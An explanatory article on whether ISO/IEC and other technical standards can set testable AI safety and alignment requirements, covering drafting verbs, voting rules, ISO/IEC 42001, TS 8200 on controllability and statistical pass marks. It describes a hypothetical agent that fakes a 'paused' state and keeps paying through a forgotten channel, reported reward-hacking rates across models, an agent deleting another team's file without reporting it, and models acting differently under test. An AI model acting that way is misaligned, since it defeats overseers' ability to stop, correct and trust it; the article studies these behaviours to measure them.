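# Whether technical standards can carry AI safety and alignment requirements

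## What a technical standard is and who writes it

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets, by consensus, requirements or guidance for repeated use. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, the strength of ladders and the steps an office takes to keep its data secure. Since 2017 an international committee has also written them for artificial intelligence. The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, calls on standards bodies to develop AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.

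A law can require AI to be "safe" or "trustworthy", but engineers still need to know what to build and inspectors what to check. Standards are attractive because they could supply those details. ISO's policy brief *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance* describes their role as turning high-level principles into "concrete, actionable steps". Whether they can do this for the safety of AI systems, and for the harder problem of what goals those systems pursue and whether they accept correction, depends on how standards work.

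### Shall, should, may and can

Under the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind most international standards, a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can impose one (ISO/IEC, 2021).

The force of each sentence in a standard depends on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which is an objectively verifiable criterion that nobody may deviate from while claiming to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a statement about what is possible. In the drafting rules' examples, electrical connectors "shall" have the electrical characteristics set out in a named standard, their wiring "should" take account of the cable's diameter, one named test "may" replace another for certain hardware that has already qualified, and use in a corrosive atmosphere "can" make the lock fail. Only the "shall" sentence binds a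 manufacturer who wants to claim conformity. A part of a standard with that force is called a normative clause.

The rules forbid drafters from using "must" for a requirement, because that word is reserved for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature or the building rules of a country with earthquakes. They also forbid "may not", because readers can take it to mean either that something is banned or that it is not required. Engineers at the IEEE, a professional association that also publishes standards, use the same four verbs, as IEEE SA's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* sets out.

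Ignoring a standard's softer wording can harm a company. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warn that judges and business partners may still expect a firm to have known and followed such content. They advise committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving the matter out.

### Requirements on products and requirements on people

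ISO and IEC tell their committees to write requirements in terms of performance whenever possible, and they give the example of a table. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. A performance requirement sets a measured result, with a test method and a threshold. For example, the table must stay upright and intact under a stated load, but the carpenter can choose the legs. A process requirement covers what an organisation does, such as inspecting every delivery of timber and keeping a record. Meeting a process requirement does not guarantee that the table will hold the load.

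In their drafting rules, ISO and IEC usually prefer tests on the finished product to requirements on how it is made. They allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where an inspector may need to watch the manufacture. They also acknowledge that performance tests can become long, complicated and expensive. They accept that no committee can list every performance requirement for most complex products, and suggest that the supplier publish performance data instead, except where health and safety are concerned.

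AI standardisation has leaned towards standards for processes. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is a management-system standard. It consists of process requirements, and an organisation can be certified against it. ISO (2023) says it covers policies and procedures across the organisation, not the details of specific AI applications.

Standards also differ in who benefits from them. A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together, as when any phone can join any Wi-Fi network. It needs little outside enforcement, because a maker who departs from it loses customers. A safety standard sets a minimum level of protection, which costs money, and the benefit may go to people who never bought the product. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, expected market incentives to lead companies to write product standards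 for AI, but thought those incentives too weak to produce standards for fundamental research and other work far from a commercial product. Much of what a laboratory does while training a model is work of this kind.

### The bodies and their documents

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are both made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, created a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, and traces it to a resolution at a meeting in Vladivostok. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as the subcommittee's chair until the end of 2027. SC 42's programme covers terminology, data quality, trustworthiness, testing and governance.

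The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, though companies and universities can join its technical work. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are the counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards that the European Commission requested to support the EU's AI Act. Individual engineers and companies, rather than countries, develop IEEE standards. NIST, the measurement institute of the US Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary frameworks and contributes to other bodies' standards, but it is not a regulator. In China, the Standardization Administration oversees national standards, and technical committees such as TC260, which handles cybersecurity, draft them.

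These bodies publish several kinds of document, and the label matters more than newcomers tend to expect. The ISO and IEC rows below follow the procedural rules in ISO/IEC (2026) and the drafting rules.

| Document | May it contain requirements? | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard (ISO or IEC) | Yes | Voluntary; faces the strictest voting rule of the ISO and IEC types |
| Technical Specification | Yes | Voluntary; suits subjects still in development or short of full agreement |
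| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | Voluntary; meets an urgent need and lapses within six years unless a committee converts it |
| Technical Report | No | Information only |
| ITU Recommendation | Yes | Voluntary until a state writes it into law |
| European standard (EN) | Yes | Voluntary for companies; national bodies have to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |
| National standard | Yes | Usually voluntary, though China also issues mandatory ones |

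A Technical Report can have an ISO number and look much like a standard, but it is not allowed to contain even a recommendation, so there is nothing in it to conform to.

The same standard can also be published under several names. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) is the Australian adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 submitted the same standard for European enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Slovenia published the European version as a national standard in May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). Bisconti and Galisai's *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a standard gives companies a legal benefit under the AI Act, a presumption of conformity, only when the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal, so the EN prefix alone is not enough.

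### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is a convenient example of how a standard moves through the system. The deadlines and votes described here come from the 2026 rules, but ISO/IEC 42001 was developed under earlier editions, which differed in places.

A project begins with a proposal, which a national body or the committee's own secretariat, among others, can submit. The committee's P-members, the national bodies that have committed to participate and vote, then vote on it. O-members observe and comment. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal, and in a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five must nominate experts to do the work. For ISO/IEC 42001, the timeline in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) starts on 26 August 2020, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020) lists it among the committee's new projects two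 weeks later.

Committee members can disagree even about whether to put a proposal to a vote. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to open a twelve-week ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained.

After approval, experts in a working group prepare a working draft. National P-members appoint most of them, but the experts act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and national bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on each version. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's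 leadership must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the leadership may record the objection and proceed, and the objector can appeal.

At the enquiry stage the draft leaves the committee, and every national body in the parent organisations may vote on it for twelve weeks, one vote per country. The draft passes if it meets two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
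- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote. If 21 P-members vote in favour and 9 against, the draft passes the two-thirds test with 70 per cent. It still fails if two of the other ten countries vote against it, because 11 negative votes out of 40 is 27.5 per cent, above the one-quarter limit. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore block a text.

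The public draft of ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 9 November 2022, and the British standards body took comments on it until early January 2023. A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft, which can't be changed technically, and the national bodies vote again under the same two tests. Voting on the final draft of 42001, ISO/IEC (2023), ran for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2023; the current rules allow six. ISO and IEC published the 51-page standard on 18 December.

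The first and last dates are almost forty months apart. The 2026 rules cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The final vote on 42001 opened in month 38, so a project on the same timetable today would be at or over the limit. A committee has to review a first edition within five years of publication, and can then confirm, revise or withdraw it.

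### What it would take to carry an alignment requirement

Safety, for an AI system, means that the risk of harm from it stays at a level people can accept, whether the harm would come from a malfunction, from misuse or from the system's pursuit of the wrong goal. Alignment is a narrower idea. An alignment property concerns what a model pursues or how it treats oversight, as distinct from how well it performs a task. Three examples:

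- the model accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and does not work around them;
- it reports honestly on its own work, including the steps it skipped;
- it behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of a test.

If a medical model misses a tumour, it has a performance problem, which a test of diagnostic accuracy can detect. The same test would not reveal an alignment problem, such as a model that finds every tumour but falsifies the record of which scans it examined. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has done work close to this subject. Its *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024) lists ISO/IEC 8200, a document on controllability, among the committee's recent publications.

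A standard can set a requirement on such a property only under four conditions. First, drafters must be able to write the requirement precisely. The drafting rules forbid "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" because they are subjective, and would presumably forbid "sufficiently honest" for the same reason.

A requirement in a standard must also be checkable. Committees may not specify the stability, reliability or lifetime of a product unless they know a test that can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. This rule is hard to apply to alignment because much of the worry is about behaviour that appears late, or only outside the test. Even ordinary AI testing is hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and they propose that standards define reproducibility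 as the stability of measured properties, not as identical results.

Companies need a reason to comply with a standard. They follow a compatibility standard because otherwise their products may not work with others. For a requirement that a model accept shutdown, the reason would have to come from a law, a contract, an insurer or a customer who insists on it.

Finally, the drafting body has to agree on the text while it is still useful. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) strongly favours international standards but concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with the pace of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 took forty months, even though it did not have to settle how any particular model should behave.

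## What the international AI standards require

International AI standards deal mostly with vocabulary, data, measurement and management. India has adopted 32 international documents on AI and big data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026) classifies nine as terminology, one as a system standard and none as a safety standard or a method of test, but the other 22 are listed as "others" or have no class. Eight published or draft documents relate most directly to safety. Of these, ISO/IEC 42001 is the one outside auditors use to certify companies, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 comes closest to addressing an alignment property.

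### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

India's edition of the standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the ISO/IEC text unchanged. To see what it requires, suppose a company called Pellworth wants a certificate. Pellworth sells hospitals an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices, flags the suspicious ones and pays the rest.

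Pellworth first has to set the scope of its management system. It must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, such as hospitals and regulators, and then document the system's boundaries. The scope may cover only part of the company. If Pellworth included the payment agent but left out the team training the agent's successor, the certificate would not cover the successor.

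Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and the company sets its risk criteria. Clause 6.1.1 requires every organisation to have criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but does not set them. Pellworth decides that it can accept one wrong payment in 1,000 and a competitor decides on one in 100,000, and both have met the clause unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

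In the risk assessment, Pellworth identifies what could go wrong, estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges the likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. It must design the process so that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results. It must also carry out an impact assessment covering both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Pellworth might find, for example, that a wrongly blocked invoice could leave a small supplier unable to pay wages. It must consider that finding in its risk assessment, but can decide whether to disclose the finding to anyone outside.

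The next step is to choose controls, the measures that keep a risk in check. Annex A lists 38, and 25 of them require the organisation to document something, such as a policy, its data sources or a deployment plan. A few are more concrete. For instance, a company that adopts the control on event logs has to keep them at least while the system is in use. No company has to adopt all 38. Pellworth works out which controls it needs, checks them against the annex and adds its own where the annex doesn't cover a risk, perhaps a human signature on any payment above €10,000. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and excluded. If it buys its model from another developer, it might exclude the control on preparing training data. Finally, designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

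One of the controls concerns testing. It requires an organisation to define how it will verify the system and by what criteria. The accompanying guidance gives the F1 score as an example of a metric. For a system that flags fraud,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of frauds it catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of frauds it misses. Suppose Pellworth tests its agent on a batch containing 100 fraudulent invoices, and the agent catches 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 20 genuine ones. Its F1 score is 160/200, or 0.8. The agent passes if Pellworth has set the target at 0.75 and fails if the target is 0.9. The standard leaves that choice to Pellworth. When a system falls short, the guidance is to reconsider its intended use, the way the company handles its impacts, or the performance requirements themselves.

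Once the system is running, Pellworth must repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must also audit the management system internally against its own rules and the standard's, using auditors who can be objective. Top management reviews the results, and the company has to correct any failure to conform.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require Pellworth to seek a certificate. If Pellworth seeks one, it hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for such bodies. An outside auditor can fault Pellworth for having no risk criteria or for ignoring the ones it has. But 42001 sets no maximum error rate that would make one wrong payment in 1,000 too many.

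This freedom makes sense because the standard applies to organisations of any size and type, and an error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could kill patients if the system set drug doses. The paperwork also has some value, since a hospital or a court can hold Pellworth to the criteria it wrote down. But the standard does little for alignment. The guidance lists controllability as one of many things a company's development process should consider. A company can use 42001 to manage resistance to correction if it regards that as a serious risk, but it can probably still get a certificate without ever having thought about it.

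### Guidance on risk, impact and security

Three other documents offer advice on tasks that 42001 imposes or touches on. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, covers risk management, and organisations can customise it to their own context (ISO/IEC, 2023). It could help Pellworth decide how to look for risks, but Pellworth cannot fail it the way it can fail 42001.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, how to do it and what to record. The obligation to do one comes from ISO/IEC 42001.

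ISO/IEC 27090, still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, such as model theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It comes from SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security. Security partly overlaps with alignment, because a hijacked agent and an agent with the wrong goal can do the same damage. Defences such as limiting which accounts an agent can reach help in both cases, but checking data for tampering does little if the fault lies in what the developer chose to reward.

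### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as the sensor that cuts power to a factory robot when someone steps too close. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: as part of the protective function, such as a camera system that recognises the person; to control equipment that a conventional protective function keeps safe; and to help engineers design the protection.

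The report gives several reasons why the first of these is hard. It is difficult to show that a learned model meets safety requirements when nobody has a scientific model of the process. Training on frequent cases can make the model worse at handling rare but dangerous ones. If the model continues to learn in use, its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested. The report also lists the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage among the problems of verification.

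One of TR 5469's remedies is a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. This is attractive for alignment because a supervisor that physically keeps a robot arm inside its cell works regardless of the software's goal. But TR 5469 uses "harm" to mean injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. An agent that falsifies its records causes no harm in this sense until something else goes wrong.

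TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it cannot contain requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which was in draft in 2025 and can contain requirements because it is a Technical Specification.

### Controllability

ISO and IEC published TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in April 2024. It deals with whether someone outside an AI system can intervene in what the system is doing. Its introduction describes it as primarily guidance, but it also has a clause of requirements, a set of controllability levels and a clause on verification and validation.

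A system is controllable, in the specification's terms, if it meets two conditions:

- it can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it;
- it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and changes state as a result.

The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a second computer program can fill the role.

A state is a stage or phase of operation. For Pellworth's agent, the states might be "reading invoices", "awaiting approval", "paying" and "paused". Such a list reduces a continuous range of internal parameters to a few labels. The specification recommends that each state mean something to the business, last long enough for people to test it, and have a defined way to enter it. Qualified staff should be able to observe it, for example through logs or debugging tools. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted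 consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe. Taken literally, this rule is demanding for a large model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and the drafters probably didn't mean it to go that far.

Intervention happens in steps. Suppose a Pellworth supervisor sees in the log that the agent is paying some invoices twice. A scheduling program, which has been the controller until now, releases the pause function, and the supervisor takes it over. The specification calls these two steps disengagement and engagement of control. It calls the pause function a control point, meaning a part of the interface where someone can apply a control. The supervisor gives the instruction to pause only after this handover, and the agent then moves from "paying" to "paused".

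The specification separates the handover of control from the instruction because each can fail in its own way. The supervisor may believe she has control while the scheduler still holds it, or she may have control and press the wrong button. The specification also takes into account the time and energy an intervention uses and its side effects. For example, an agent stopped partway through may have paid half the suppliers and left the others waiting. According to the introduction, a transfer ideally stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, but "reasonable" is too vague to serve as a requirement.

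TS 8200 also treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI's work and one that provides the control. Pellworth could build the control system into its payment gateway, so that the gateway blocks any payment without a live authorisation. The agent could not then pay through the gateway after a pause, whether or not it "accepted" the instruction to pause, and Pellworth would not need to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

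It is less clear whether the specification covers a system that resists being stopped. For example, training might have rewarded the agent for clearing every invoice by the end of the day. When the supervisor pauses it at three o'clock, the agent might record its state as "paused" but pay the remaining suppliers through a second bank connection that everyone had forgotten. On a plain reading, it would fail both conditions because it showed the controller a false state and did not execute the instruction, so Pellworth could not honestly call it controllable.

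The wording about failure, however, seems to describe breakdowns. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The possible reasons include an interrupted connection, limited resources, security and "system defection", which, listed beside a lost connection, probably means a defect rather than disloyalty. The list is open, so a reader could add resistance to it. The word "cannot" is harder to reconcile with resistance, because Pellworth's agent is able to stop and carries on anyway. The original project proposal, as published by BSI, the British standards body, also presents external control as a way to keep systems behaving as intended and within functional safety limits.

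Pellworth's agent never changed its goal. It kept clearing invoices, as it had been trained to, and the pause was in the way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts the risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, will lead an agent to evade oversight among the practical problems facing companies that sell agents. Some specialists would still say that the drafters had no need to go further. The same paper assigns a system that changes its own goals without outside control to "the domain of science fiction", but an agent can evade oversight without changing its goals.

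The larger difficulty is getting evidence of control. If the agent writes its own log, the supervisor is relying on the agent to report whether she controls it. Pellworth can reduce this problem by comparing the log with the bank's records. It can also test the pause function, but if the agent has no invoices waiting and no second bank connection, the test would show only that the function works when the agent has nothing to gain by ignoring it. TS 8200 gives Pellworth a usable definition of control and a way to design for it, but an assessor looking for resistance would still have to devise a situation in which the agent might resist.

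### Human oversight

TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105, which had reached the committee-draft stage by April 2025, covers the person doing the overseeing.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of future oversight checks, from checklists to experiments. A checklist covers items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, people monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the system correctly. Pellworth's agent would pass the checklist because it has a stop button. An experiment might catch the hidden payments, but only if the researchers monitored the bank accounts as well as the screen.

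A checklist can show only that the company took certain steps. The experiment costs much more, and its result applies only to the system, overseers and setting tested. But it produces a number, such as the share of wrong payments that overseers caught, which a committee could turn into a performance requirement.

### Requirements, guidance and numbers

| Document | Subject | Status | Requirement or guidance | Process or performance |
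|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Published December 2023 | Requirements, with guidance in an annex | Process |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Published February 2023 | Guidance | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | Published 2025 | Guidance | Process |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Published January 2024 | Information only | Both, without obligations |
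| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety, successor to TR 5469 | Draft in 2025 | May contain requirements | Open while in draft |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats | Draft in 2025 | Guidance | Mainly process |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Committee draft in April 2025 | Guidance | Open while in draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published April 2024 | Mainly guidance, with a clause of requirements | Closest to performance: what the system can do |

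None of the five published documents appears to set a binding numeric threshold for how an AI system behaves. Three could not, because they contain only guidance or information. ISO/IEC 42001 could, but it leaves the figures to each organisation. TS 8200 similarly defines a stable state as one in which the system's parameters vary only within a tolerance determined by business requirements.

The standards cover metrics but don't set a minimum score that a system must reach. ISO lists metrics and benchmarks among the things its standards provide, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers to a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, for measures such as the F1 score.

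Standards in other areas of safety engineering commonly set pass marks. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four levels of stringency. For a protective function in continuous use, the strictest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can support such a figure with long records of how relays and circuits fail. Before setting a pass mark for how an AI agent responds to a stop instruction, a committee would have to decide what counts as a failure and which situations to test.

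## Writing an alignment property as a testable requirement

A test clause for a wooden table might read: "A table from the production line, standing on a level floor, shall carry 100 kilograms at the centre of its top for one hour without cracking or tipping." It needs six components:

- an object to test, here a table from the production line rather than a prototype;
- a defined property, the absence of cracking and tipping;
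- a measurement procedure, covering where and how to place the load;
- a threshold, 100 kilograms for one hour;
- stated conditions, such as the level floor;
- agreement between independent laboratories, so that two of them testing the same table reach the same verdict.

A committee can write the first five without laboratory work, but to establish the sixth it has to send tables to several laboratories and compare the results.

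An AI agent that pays a hospital's invoices consists of a model, its instructions, its tools and any filters around it, and changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour. The clause therefore has to name a version of the whole configuration, not just the model. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers declare which parts of the system give variable results and supply a packaged copy of the test environment so that outsiders can rerun the tests.

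The four draft clauses below apply to Pellworth, the imaginary company that sells invoice agents to hospitals. They go from the easiest property to the hardest, and each fails at a different component.

### How many clean runs a threshold needs

Suppose a laboratory gives Pellworth's agent n tasks and sees no failure. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily stay out of a short test. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean ones is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

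(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a laboratory that sees one needs roughly 475 runs to support 1 per cent.

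Three million runs are more feasible for software than they would be for tables. At ten minutes each they take 57 years of running time, but a laboratory with 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in three weeks. It is harder to find three million tasks that differ enough to count as independent. If the agent does the same thing every time it meets a given task, repeating the task adds no evidence. A laboratory that runs 25 scenarios many times then has only 25 pieces of evidence, and a perfect record supports an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the failure rate.

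The bound also covers only the kind of work that the laboratory sampled. Suppose a share w of the agent's real work is of some other kind, with its own failure rate q. The overall rate is then

(1 − w)p + wq,

and the test says nothing about q. More runs of the same test shrink p and leave the second term untouched. Developers know this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, concedes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

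### Robustness to altered inputs

A robust system keeps working when its inputs change. That definition is too vague to serve as a testable requirement, and European law makes it only slightly more precise. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), an ISO/IEC technical report that the European bodies have adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. That can't be tested either, because no laboratory can reproduce every circumstance.

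Tamponi and colleagues propose to split the word into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and which changes it has to withstand. For Pellworth's agent, the answer to the first could be the share of frauds it misses. The changes could include natural ones, such as a poor scan or an unfamiliar layout, and adversarial ones, such as a supplier's name that a fraudster has misspelt on purpose. With those answers, a committee can write a clause:

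> When the laboratory alters the test invoices in the ways listed in Annex A, the share of frauds that the system misses shall not rise by more than two percentage points.

The requirement has most of the components it needs. Two laboratories using the same invoices and the same list of alterations should get similar results if they run enough invoices to average out chance. The threshold is the first part to fail, because there is no engineering reason to set the limit at two points rather than one or ten.

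The choice of what to count is open to the same objection. An agent that flagged every invoice as fraudulent would pass this clause, since it would miss no frauds before or after the alterations. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite example, a skin-cancer app with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which never reported it could score about as well. To fix the Pellworth clause, the committee would have to limit false alarms, and so decide how many small suppliers may have their payments delayed to prevent one fraud against a hospital. The paper calls such decisions "techno-normative" and identifies four in any evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the pass mark.

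This is still the mildest of the four failures, because a committee of hospitals, suppliers and payment firms could agree on the number.

### Staying within granted permissions

The clause for permissions could count attempts to go beyond them:

> In 3,000 runs on tasks of the kind described in Annex B, the agent shall not attempt to use an account, tool or network address outside the list of permissions supplied with the task.

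A result with no violations would support a bound of 0.1 per cent. The written list largely defines the property, but it leaves some things out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. If the list allowed the agent to delete files in that store, the deletion would not break the clause.

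The draft counts attempts because Pellworth's payment gateway may block the forbidden ones, and a laboratory that counted only completed payments would be testing the gateway rather than the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly switched off the filters that normally block unsanctioned cyber activity when it put GPT-6 Astra through simulated exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A hospital buying the finished product would also want the figure with the filters on, so the clause has to specify whether its figure is measured with them on or off.

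Cheating, also called reward hacking, is the closest behaviour to this clause that laboratories already measure on a large scale. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. The definition applies whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone, so a laboratory can identify cheating from the record of what the agent did.

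The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows that such behaviour can be measured and compared. It gives ordinary tasks to agents built on 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a buyer could reasonably act on it.

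A pass mark is harder to get right than a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If a standard set the limit at 5 per cent, the model would pass on its measured rate but fail on the upper end of the interval, so the committee would have to choose which figure to use or pay for more scenarios. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This protects the test from companies that would tune their products to it, but it prevents a second laboratory from repeating the measurement.

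The first problem with the permissions clause is its stated conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty automated test, which only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade such tricks. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among agents working in teams that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94 per cent cheated. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

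Suppose a laboratory had tested this model alone and published the 7 per cent rate. If a tenth of the agent's real work involved a record containing an accepted cheat, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 94, or about 16 per cent.

The committee could add shared records to its list of conditions, but the next gap may be much harder to notice. In another of Vaid's comparisons, all with empty records, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. The sentence is true and looks harmless, so few people drafting an annex would think to control for it. AI review, an obvious safeguard, also did less than one might hope. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the record marked nearly all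 of those cheats as rejected.

Vaid's set-up was harsh, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 per cent for one OpenAI model and from 9 to 86 per cent for another, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, those 84 cases support an upper bound of about 3.5 per cent. Gray Swan measured a higher rate for the same model, 4.1 per cent, but the two results do not conflict because the bound applies only to Vaid's programming problems, not to Gray Swan's scenarios.

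Laboratories are also not yet close to agreeing on results. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, checked every run for cheating, and found it in 37.1 per cent of the passes under the baseline instructions. Two earlier audits of similar work found 0.3 and 3.4 per cent. The figures differ partly because the 0.3 per cent is a share of all logs, while the other two are shares of successful runs. One model did not cheat at all in the baseline condition, but 23 tasks are too few to put the upper bound on its cheating rate below about 12 per cent.

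Laboratories also detect cheating with different tools. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. AISI treats the results of its automated monitor as lower bounds for the same reason. If a monitor catches a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). For 300 runs, a monitor that misses one failure in five raises the bound from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

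Committees can deal with this kind of disagreement by fixing the denominator, specifying the monitor and circulating a common set of recorded runs to see whether laboratories label them alike. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made a start by comparing three detection methods with human review and with each other. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. It would presumably do worse in ambiguous ones, as human referees do.

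### Accepting shutdown or correction

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, already supplies most of the definition for a clause on shutdown: the system shows its state to a controller and carries out the controller's instructions. A committee could build on it like this:

> When an authorised controller sends a stop instruction during any task described in Annex C, the agent shall start no further action through any channel more than five seconds later, and shall report its state correctly.

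People are likely to argue less about the threshold here than in the robustness clause, because hardly anyone wants an agent that ignores one stop instruction in fifty. Some might prefer a time limit of two seconds or ten, and an agent partway through a payment may need to complete or cancel it before stopping.

The measurement procedure fails first. As with Pellworth's hidden payments, the laboratory has to give the agent a reason to keep going, and a situation arranged to do so can look staged. If the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently as a result, the laboratory is measuring only how the model behaves in tests.

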